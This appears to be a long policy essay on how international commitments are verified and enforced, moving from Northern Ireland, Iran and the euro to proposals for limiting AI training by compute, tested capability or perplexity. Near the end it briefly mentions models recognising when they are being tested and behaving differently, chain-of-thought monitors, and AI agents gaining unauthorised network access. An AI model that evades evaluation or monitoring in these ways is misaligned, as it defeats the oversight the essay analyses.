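The last stage came in 2005. On 26 September de Chastelain announced that his commission had watched the IRA put very large quantities of arms beyond use and believed these were its whole arsenal. The amounts matched estimates by the British and Irish security forces. A Catholic priest and a Methodist minister had also watched.

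People could tell from the date only that the IRA was late. The commission gave the IRA a way to disarm without surrendering to the British army. A 1997 law barred prosecutors from charging people with possessing weapons they gave up through the official scheme, and prohibited forensic tests that might link those weapons to old crimes. The commission also gave unionists a source of information besides the IRA, and it kept working after both target dates had passed.

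Many unionists still wanted more evidence. The commission published no photographs or inventory, and the unionist leader Ian Paisley complained about both omissions. In February 2006 a separate monitoring body said it had heard that the IRA had kept some weapons, though it could not say how many. Unionists and Sinn Féin did not share power again until May 2007.

One later date did seem to produce results. The legal protection for people handing over weapons was due to end on 9 February 2010. The main unionist paramilitary groups disarmed in the preceding months, and a small republican group announced the day before the deadline that it had disarmed too. Anyone who missed this date would lose the legal protection, which was not true of the May 2000 target.

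### Do verifiers make promises credible?

The usual argument for verifiers is that they make a state's promises credible to its rivals. A sceptic would reply that states accept inspectors only when they already mean to comply, so a good record under inspection reflects which states signed up rather than the effect of inspection. Northern Ireland gives this objection some support, because the commission existed for four years before the IRA destroyed any weapons, and the changes in the meantime were mostly political. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that two rivals must be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how to enforce it.

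But even if the sceptic is mostly right, verifiers are useful. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival means to comply. A rival that does will always accept inspectors, while one that plans to cheat will accept them only one time in five, for fear of being caught. If the rival accepts, the chance that it is sincere rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times0.2}\approx 83\%.$$

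The inspectors let a sincere state distinguish itself from an insincere one without changing anyone's intentions. This works only if inspections are strict enough to deter cheats from accepting them. If cheats always accept, the figure stays at 50%.

Intentions can also change after a state has signed. Iran probably meant to keep the deal in 2016 but no longer did by 2019. The agency measured the stockpile, so other governments knew how large it was and how fast it was growing. This gave them a longer response window, the time a party has to act after a breakout begins and before it becomes decisive. They had years to respond to Iran's breaches but failed to agree on what to do.

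Iraq is a counterexample to the sceptic's claim. It accepted inspectors as a condition of the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War, but tried to hide much of its weapons programme. The inspectors uncovered and dismantled a secret effort to build a nuclear bomb. They could do this because Iraq had been defeated and was under heavy sanctions, so the case is not a model for an agreement among great powers.

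### When inspection is itself a threat

Even a state that is willing to comply may refuse inspectors, because monitoring that reveals enough to assure a rival of its compliance may also reveal enough to endanger it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. According to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the information that shows compliance can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

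Let $t$ stand for how much an inspection reveals. The rival needs at least $t_{\min}$ before it will trust the agreement, and the inspected state can safely show at most $t_{\max}$. A deal is possible only if

$$t_{\min}\ \le\ t_{\max}.$$

The minimum monitoring a deal needs rises if weapons are easy to hide or if a little cheating could be decisive. The maximum a state will accept falls if it fears attack. When the minimum exceeds the maximum, the two sides may be unable to make a deal even if both prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

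In Iraq the fear was well founded, because American intelligence used the UN inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security forces, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of those forces. Iraq had destroyed its stocks of chemical weapons in 1991, as investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion. But it never gave inspectors enough access to prove this, and suspicion that it still had such weapons helped bring about the invasion.

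Iran now makes a similar argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also wanted assurances that the agency's information would stay confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for details of Iran's nuclear programme. The agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing started.

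A state that wants to hide a weapons programme would say the same things, and an outsider can't easily tell the difference. Iran had also reduced inspectors' access in 2021, long before the bombing. Its parliament ordered the cut soon after assassins killed a leading nuclear scientist, but Iran offered to restore access in return for sanctions relief, so security was not its only concern.

Negotiators can sometimes reach a deal by limiting what inspectors may see or disclose. Early Cold War treaties restricted missile launchers, which satellites could count, so neither side had to admit foreign inspectors. In Northern Ireland the commission kept the details of what it saw confidential, which helped the IRA accept it. But when the IRA destroyed a third batch of weapons in October 2003, de Chastelain could not say what was in it, so the main unionist party put a deal to restore power-sharing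 on hold. Inspections of chips and data centres would need a similar balance between confidentiality and disclosure, because they could expose trade secrets and military work as well as breaches.

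## Enforcement by political will alone

Many international promises have no inspectors and no agreed penalty. Whether governments keep them depends on political will, their readiness to keep or enforce a promise when no outside body checks or compels them. Even then, breaking a promise can be costly. Let $G$ be what a government gains by breaking it. The promise holds if

$$vR + D + W \ \ge\ G.$$

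Here $R$ is what the government loses in later dealings if others stop trusting it, and $v$ is the chance that they see what it did and agree that it was a breach. $D$ is what it loses at home, with voters, courts or companies that wanted the promise kept. $W$ is the value of investments that are useful only if the promise holds. For example, a bank that has rebuilt its computers for a new currency will want that currency to arrive so that it can use them. The money already spent is not a reason to carry on, because it is gone either way.

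Suppose a government would gain 10 by breaking its word. Others would make it lose 20 if they noticed and agreed, but the chance of that is only 25%, so the expected loss from damage to its reputation is 5. Trouble at home adds 3 and wasted investment adds 4, bringing the total to 12, which is more than the government would gain. Without the investment, the total would be 8, which is too little to deter it.

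The formula leaves out the effect of a default rule. If a promise takes effect unless someone stops it, a government that has second thoughts must persuade others to act, because hesitating won't stop it.

### How the euro started on time

Western European governments first set a date for a common currency in the early 1970s. A group led by Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, had proposed monetary union by 1980. Exchange-rate turmoil and the oil crisis derailed the plan, and the deadline passed without consequence because no rule required anything to happen in 1980.

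The Maastricht Treaty, which twelve states signed in February 1992, set a default start date for monetary union. Leaders could choose an earlier date if they found by the end of 1996 that a majority of members were ready. If they had set no date by the end of 1997, the union would begin on 1 January 1999 with whichever countries qualified, however few. In December 1996 the leaders found that a majority was not ready, so the 1999 date applied.

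To qualify, a country was supposed to keep its annual budget deficit to 3% of its gross domestic product (GDP) and its government debt to 60%. It also had to meet tests on inflation, interest rates and exchange rates. A country with more debt could still pass the debt test if its debt was "sufficiently diminishing and approaching the reference value at a satisfactory pace". The treaty gave no figure for "sufficiently" or "satisfactory".

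In May 1998 the leaders admitted eleven countries. Only France, Luxembourg and Finland had debts below 60% of GDP. These are the figures for the other eight, as the governments reported them at the time:

| Country admitted | Debt in 1996, % of GDP | Debt in 1997, % of GDP | Deficit in 1997, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 126.9 | 122.2 | 2.1 |
| Italy | 124.0 | 121.6 | 2.7 |
| Netherlands | 77.2 | 72.1 | 1.4 |
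| Spain | 70.1 | 68.8 | 2.6 |
| Ireland | 72.7 | 66.3 | Surplus of 0.9 |
| Austria | 69.5 | 66.1 | 2.5 |
| Portugal | 65.0 | 62.0 | 2.5 |
| Germany | 60.4 | 61.3 | 2.7 |

Italy's debt had peaked at 124.9% of GDP in 1994 and had fallen by about 1.1 points a year since. At that pace it would have taken another 56 years to reach 60%. Germany's debt was just over 60% of GDP but rising, so it did not meet the terms of the exception for falling debt. The European Monetary Institute, the forerunner of the European Central Bank, reported "ongoing concern" about Belgium and Italy, but it could only advise the governments, which judged one another and made the decision.

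The fixed date made it harder to apply the debt threshold strictly. A strict test would have left a union of only France, Luxembourg and Finland, which would have been pointless. Luxembourg's membership was also a problem, because it already shared a currency with Belgium, which failed the test. With the start date settled, governments had to relax the debt test or give up the project. Relaxing the test was easier, because the treaty let them do it by interpretation, while changing the date would have required an amendment ratified by every member.

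The date may have held because the German and French leaders were determined to keep it, rather than because of the default rule. Germany's constitutional court had said in 1993 that the date was more a target than a legally enforceable deadline, and in February 1998 155 German economists called for an orderly postponement. Chancellor Helmut Kohl could probably have delayed the union. The default still helped, because he did not need to win a fresh decision to proceed. Investors also came to expect the union to start on time. In early 1995 Italy paid about six percentage points more than Germany to borrow for ten years, and by the end of 1997 the difference was well under one point. A delay would have put those savings at risk, so the belief that the union would start gave governments another reason to start it, the opposite of what happened in the flood plain example.

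The treaty could not make Sweden adopt the euro, even though Sweden, unlike Britain and Denmark, had no exemption. Sweden avoided qualifying by staying out of the exchange-rate system that candidates had to take part in. Its voters rejected the euro in 2003, and nobody has forced the country to adopt it since.

### What happened to the thresholds afterwards

The deficit threshold had more effect than the debt threshold, at least before 1998. Italy cut its deficit from 6.7% of GDP in 1996 to 2.7% in 1997, partly with a one-off "tax for Europe". France reached exactly 3.0% with the help of a large payment from France Télécom in return for the state taking on its pension liabilities. Some of this was accounting, but much of Italy's deficit reduction was real, and it came while the country still had something to gain by meeting the threshold.

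Once countries had joined the euro, the prospect of membership no longer gave them a reason to keep their deficits down. A 1997 pact kept the 3% limit and added possible fines, but a majority of governments had to vote for each step. By November 2003 France and Germany had both exceeded the limit, and the other finance ministers put the procedure against them on hold. Greece, which joined in 2001, had qualified on a reported deficit below 3% for 1999. In 2004 the European Union's statistical office revised that figure to 3.4%. The office got real powers to audit national accounts only in 2010, after Greece had revealed a far larger deficit.

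In 2011 the European Union reversed the vote on fines in the euro area, so that a fine proposed by the European Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it. The Iran deal later reversed the vote on sanctions relief in a similar way. Spain and Portugal faced fines in 2016, but the Commission proposed setting them at zero. A reverse vote makes it harder for governments to block a penalty, but somebody still has to propose one.

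### Fifty years for Hong Kong

China and Britain signed a Joint Declaration on Hong Kong in 1984. Britain would hand over the territory on 1 July 1997, and China promised that Hong Kong's capitalist system, rights and freedoms would remain unchanged for 50 years, until 2047. The declaration is a treaty, and both governments registered it with the United Nations. The declaration set up a joint group to discuss the transition but called the group "an organ for liaison and not an organ of power", and the group stopped work at the start of 2000. No court can hear a dispute about the declaration unless both sides agree.

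Britain says that China has broken its promise. It called the national security law that Beijing imposed in June 2020 a clear and serious breach. Since March 2021, when Beijing rewrote Hong Kong's election rules to admit only candidates it considers patriots, Britain has said that China is in a state of ongoing non-compliance. China says that it has kept its promise, that the security law restored order after the violent protests of 2019, and that Britain has had no right to supervise Hong Kong since the handover. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance.

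Hong Kong's economy fell from about 18% of the size of the mainland's in 1997 to about 2% by 2020, so China had much less to lose by damaging it. This is the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Britain suspended its extradition treaty and opened a route to citizenship, which more than 150,000 people from Hong Kong have used to move to Britain. That helped the people who left, but it did little to make China reconsider.

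The promise's supporters in Hong Kong could not protect it either. In January 2021 police arrested more than 50 opposition politicians and activists, and the newspaper *Apple Daily* closed that June after the authorities froze its assets. When a government breaks a promise by silencing the people who hold it to its word, the breach itself reduces $D$.

### Late climate plans

The Paris Agreement requires each country to submit a new climate plan every five years. The plans for 2035 were due on 10 February 2025. Only 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline, and those that missed it produced more than 80% of the world's emissions.

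The late countries faced no penalty. The agreement has a compliance committee, which can ask a late country to explain itself, but its rules forbid it to punish anyone. The default is weak too, because a country that submits nothing keeps its old plan. The UN's climate chief soon asked for plans by September instead. By the end of that month 64 countries had submitted one, and more than 110 had done so by the time the conference opened on 10 November. China and the European Union filed theirs only days before it opened.

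So publicity had some effect, mostly when leaders were about to meet in public. But it could not make countries carry out their plans. The United States was among the 13 that met the deadline, and a new president ordered the country out of the agreement a month after it submitted its plan.

### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

AI diplomacy has produced several dates, but none with a default like the euro's. In September 2025 campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI uses and behaviours, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and developing systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation, though the campaign does not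 endorse particular prohibitions.

The campaign's suggested steps were more modest than its headline. Governments could endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and refine them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By December they would either start work on a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or launch treaty talks themselves. Even if every step had gone to plan, negotiations would only have begun by the end of 2026, and there would have been no treaty to enforce.

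As of early December 2026, no such agreement exists. The closest thing to one is a joint statement that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada and Singapore. They asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.

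Another UN deadline has slipped. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments to start negotiations by 2026 for an agreement on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. On 21 November, states meeting in Geneva instead gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Most of the countries there supported work towards a treaty, but their support was not enough without the states that build the weapons.

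### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue of this kind in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping visited Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists what the two leaders agreed. The seventh item establishes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

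The only date in that item is for a meeting, and the channel has no threshold. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

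A channel like this relies on each government to report its own side's failures. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, China might find out anyway, so Washington would lose little by warning it. But reporting an accident inside a laboratory could reveal what the laboratory was building, and the other government would probably never learn of the accident otherwise.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had reached an understanding about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck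 by itself would violate the first version but probably not the second.

The Chinese account is broader than Bessent's and doesn't mention the armed forces. The state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out.

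Xi and President Joe Biden made an earlier, better-documented commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It appeared in a written White House statement and was echoed in an official Chinese summary, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. That commitment had no verification either, but outsiders could at least read it in both sides' accounts.

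Without an agreed text, $v$ is close to zero. Other governments can't see whether an officer or a program chose a target, and even if they could, China and the United States might still disagree about whether the choice was a breach. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) reported that several informal deals between the two countries in other areas had collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about what the terms were.

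A better argument for taking the Shenzhen understanding seriously is that neither leader wants a machine to start a war. If $G$ is small, it takes little to hold them to a promise. A small $G$ is plausible for a decision to launch a major attack, which any leader would want to make personally. It is much less plausible for fast decisions during a battle, where an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign a written pledge on military AI, although it too was non-binding. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports that 35 of the 85 countries at the meeting signed. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

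### The United Nations and American opposition

The two powers also disagree about who should make the rules. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said after the Washington summit that Beijing wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that governments should build up their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing good practice. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for international safety standards at the same meeting, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports.

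The United States has also opposed much smaller steps. France, which chairs the G7 group of rich democracies this year, proposed a working group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The French digital minister said the six other members were ready to issue a joint statement but the United States wanted to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). A White House official called the proposal vague and expressed concern about bureaucracy. France plans to try again in December, the last month of its presidency.

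France announced its own call on 9 November. Developers that sign undertake to disclose known risks and provide ways of interrupting their models. The announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). By late November, 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed. President Emmanuel Macron has suggested making acceptance of the call's principles a condition of market access, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. This condition would give the call a penalty like the ozone treaty's trade ban and would not need American consent, but governments that imposed it would have to accept losing some of the best models.

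The UN's own target is now 2027. Opening a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models (Noroeste, *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*). But when he spoke to reporters at the end of the summit, he asked governments only to "begin discussions" on it. The summit's purpose was to find common principles that states could adapt to their own systems, not to agree a treaty or binding rules (Mediafax, *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*).

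Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue his target. He intends to advise his successor to give particular attention to controlling AI. Before then, Trump expects to meet Xi at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The two leaders could use that meeting to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

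## Measuring a safety threshold for AI

A written limit on AI training has to define the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to build. Nobody can measure that danger directly, so drafters need a proxy. They could choose the computing power used to train a model, its results on tests of dangerous abilities, how well it predicts text, or a considered judgment of the risk it poses. The proxy should track the danger, be hard to manipulate, and be measurable before the model is built.

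### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of these to measure. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and an outsider can estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty based on compute thresholds. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. If either country's inspectors refused, the run could not start.

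*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with three other proposals that give a figure: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last two also cap how fast a group of chips may run, in operations per second.

| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Speed limit (FLOP per second) |
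|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

At 10^20 operations a second, a data centre would reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months. At 10^19 it would need more than three years, which would give other countries much longer to respond if they noticed.

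The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and those in earlier proposals varied even more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds as low as 10^21 FLOP, which Miotti and another co-author had proposed in 2023. Laws have set higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and the 2023 US order required reports above 10^26.

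The spread reflects how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. More compute usually makes a model more capable, but this is only an observed pattern, and compute doesn't determine what a model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability itself, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also set the threshold for their ban low as a buffer. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would forbid training new models like ones many people were already using.

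A developer could try to stay under the limit by training in a less precise number format and arguing that each operation should count for less. The draft therefore counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A developer could also further train a model that predates the treaty, so the draft caps such additional training at 10^23 FLOP.

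Other gaps are harder to close. The draft defines training as computing that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This doesn't seem to include the operations an existing model uses to write training material for a new one. It also leaves out the computing a finished model uses to work through a question, which can make the model much more capable. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include this computing.

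### A limit that loosens by itself

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. The explosive energy in a kiloton does not change over time, but a fixed compute limit permits increasingly capable models because, as Finke points out, data and algorithms keep improving.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every $h$ months. To hold capability constant, a limit that starts at $L_0$ must fall after $t$ months to

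$$L(t)=L_0\times 2^{-t/h}.$$

If $h$ is 8 months, five years contain 7.5 halvings, and a limit of 10^25 FLOP must fall to about 5.5 × 10^22. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed falls to a third each year. This means a halving every 7.6 months and lowers the limit to 4.1 × 10^22. The table adds two hypothetical cases, one where restrictions on research halve the pace and one where AI systems that help with research double it.

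| Compute needed halves every | Limit after one year (FLOP) | Limit after five years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 5.9 × 10^24 | 7.4 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 4 months | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^20 |

Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

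After a few years the limit may be too low to enforce. At the estimated pace, the ban at 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower limit in about three days. More people could break the lower limit, and smaller groups of chips are harder to find, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Mainly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban some research into better algorithms, though they concede that such a ban is normally a bad idea.

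Someone also has to lower the limit. Under the draft, the head of a technical body could do so immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. If they disagreed, the old limit would return, and what developers could get out of a run at that limit would grow by about 10% a month. Under a treaty with yearly reviews, which Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023, it would triple between meetings.

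Drafters could reverse the default, as the Iran deal did for sanctions relief. The treaty would set limits that fall each year, like the ozone treaty's schedule, and each cut would take effect unless both countries voted to stop it. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the cuts would block harmless models, but both governments would then have a reason to suspend them. The cuts could also be too small if progress sped up, so the technical body would still need its emergency power.

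### Tested capability

A limit on what models can do would avoid this drift. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, worked through an example in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The danger he considered is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make them.

The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model can do this, two safeguards become compulsory:

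- The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice.
- It must store the model's weights (its parameters) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has them can remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

A developer that can't provide these safeguards isn't allowed to release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once tests showed the model was getting close to the tripwire.

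People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same commitment, because those who expect danger soon get early safeguards and sceptics expect to pay for little more than testing.

Establishing whether a model has reached the tripwire is difficult. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without it, but nobody could do this safely. Researchers could substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as growing a germ that can't spread between people. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future model, to learn which steps novices find hardest. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler and consisted only of questions about chemistry or biology.

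A model that can't answer such questions is probably not a useful weapons adviser, but one that can isn't necessarily dangerous, since a novice also needs help with practical work. Karnofsky's solution is a buffer that makes the safeguards due when easy tests suggest that the tripwire is near. This is cautious, but it gives a developer grounds to complain that its model is harmless. Realistic trials would settle more of these disputes, but they need many people. If novices using the model each had a 10% chance of success, a trial with 20 of them would produce no successes about 12% of the time. To rule out a 10% chance with 95% confidence, researchers would need a trial in which all of 29 novices failed.

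Developers can also manipulate the result by testing half-heartedly. Better prompts, extra tools or a little more training may bring out dangerous abilities that a quick test misses, so testers need skill, time and the motivation to find them. A company whose product is at stake may lack that motivation, and so may its government.

Capability tests also come later than compute limits, which apply before training begins. Developers have to train a model at least partly before anyone can test it, so by the time it reaches the threshold, the dangerous model already exists and a thief could copy it.

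### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that uses compute to decide which models need testing. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that already test advanced models in several countries, would set and revise the compute threshold. Public testers with access to a model's inner workings would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during its development. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. Unlike some earlier plans, this one does not exempt an international laboratory from such limits.

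The proposal does not make clear whether training may continue while the institutes are undecided about a model's risk. Under one provision, they should be convinced that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which implies that training stops until they are. The next provision requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable, which implies that training continues in the meantime. This matters because the institutes may often be undecided. Britain's institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

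The institutes would also probably not count as outside verifiers. Governments are unlikely to let foreigners examine the inner workings of their companies' most advanced models, so each institute would probably test its own country's models and the others would have to accept its results. An American institute would then decide whether to pause an American company, while under pressure from a government that fears falling behind. When the proposal appeared in early 2025, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

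### Prediction error

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous collection of text. Further training then teaches it skills such as following instructions and reasoning through problems. Perplexity measures how well the pretrained model predicts text that it has not seen before. If the model assigned a probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens its log-perplexity is

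$$\ell=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i ,$$

and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed the company's scores and proposed that developers use the measure to set shared limits. The last column of this table converts each score, $\ell$, into a typical probability for the correct token, $e^{-\ell}$, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

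| Model | Log-perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown, but probably transformative | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before going past it. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He argues that this is urgent because AI could produce a burst of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, and monitoring is unlikely to improve as quickly.

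Sam Altman backed the proposal, but it is still an outline. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal doesn't settle who would verify the milestone.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a threshold because the limit wouldn't have to be tightened as pretraining algorithms improve. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given score with fewer operations, but the score still reflects the improvement. A developer can also check the score during a run and stop when it gets close to the limit. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would undermine capability tests, but a test of raw prediction during pretraining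 gives a model less opportunity to behave differently.

The main weakness of a limit on perplexity is that it misses what models gain after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Most of that progress came from further training, especially in reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in 2023 when early results with reasoning models convinced him that machines would become meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. A perplexity limit would have missed that advance, and Pachocki acknowledges that the measure does not capture it.

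Comparing companies' models is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average error of 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. Another splits it into 200 tokens with an average error of 0.95, for a total of 190. The second model predicts the passage better despite its higher error per token. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes corrects for this, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting results this way. Microsoft was able to compare its own model, which scored 0.819, only because it uses OpenAI's method of splitting text and had access to OpenAI's test data.

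That data is OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't inspect. Pachocki concedes that a test on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. Companies have always tried to lower their scores, but a cap would reward a developer for making a model look worse. The developer could cheat by leaving most code out of pretraining and teaching the model to program later. An outside verifier would therefore need to run the test itself, on many kinds of text.

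A given improvement is also hard to interpret. No model can reach zero, because some text is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score. If it were 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the error that better models could still eliminate, but only 17% if it were 0.40. Pachocki says that the abilities that appeared at past scores were not predictable in advance, so any estimate of the danger at 0.70 is also a guess.

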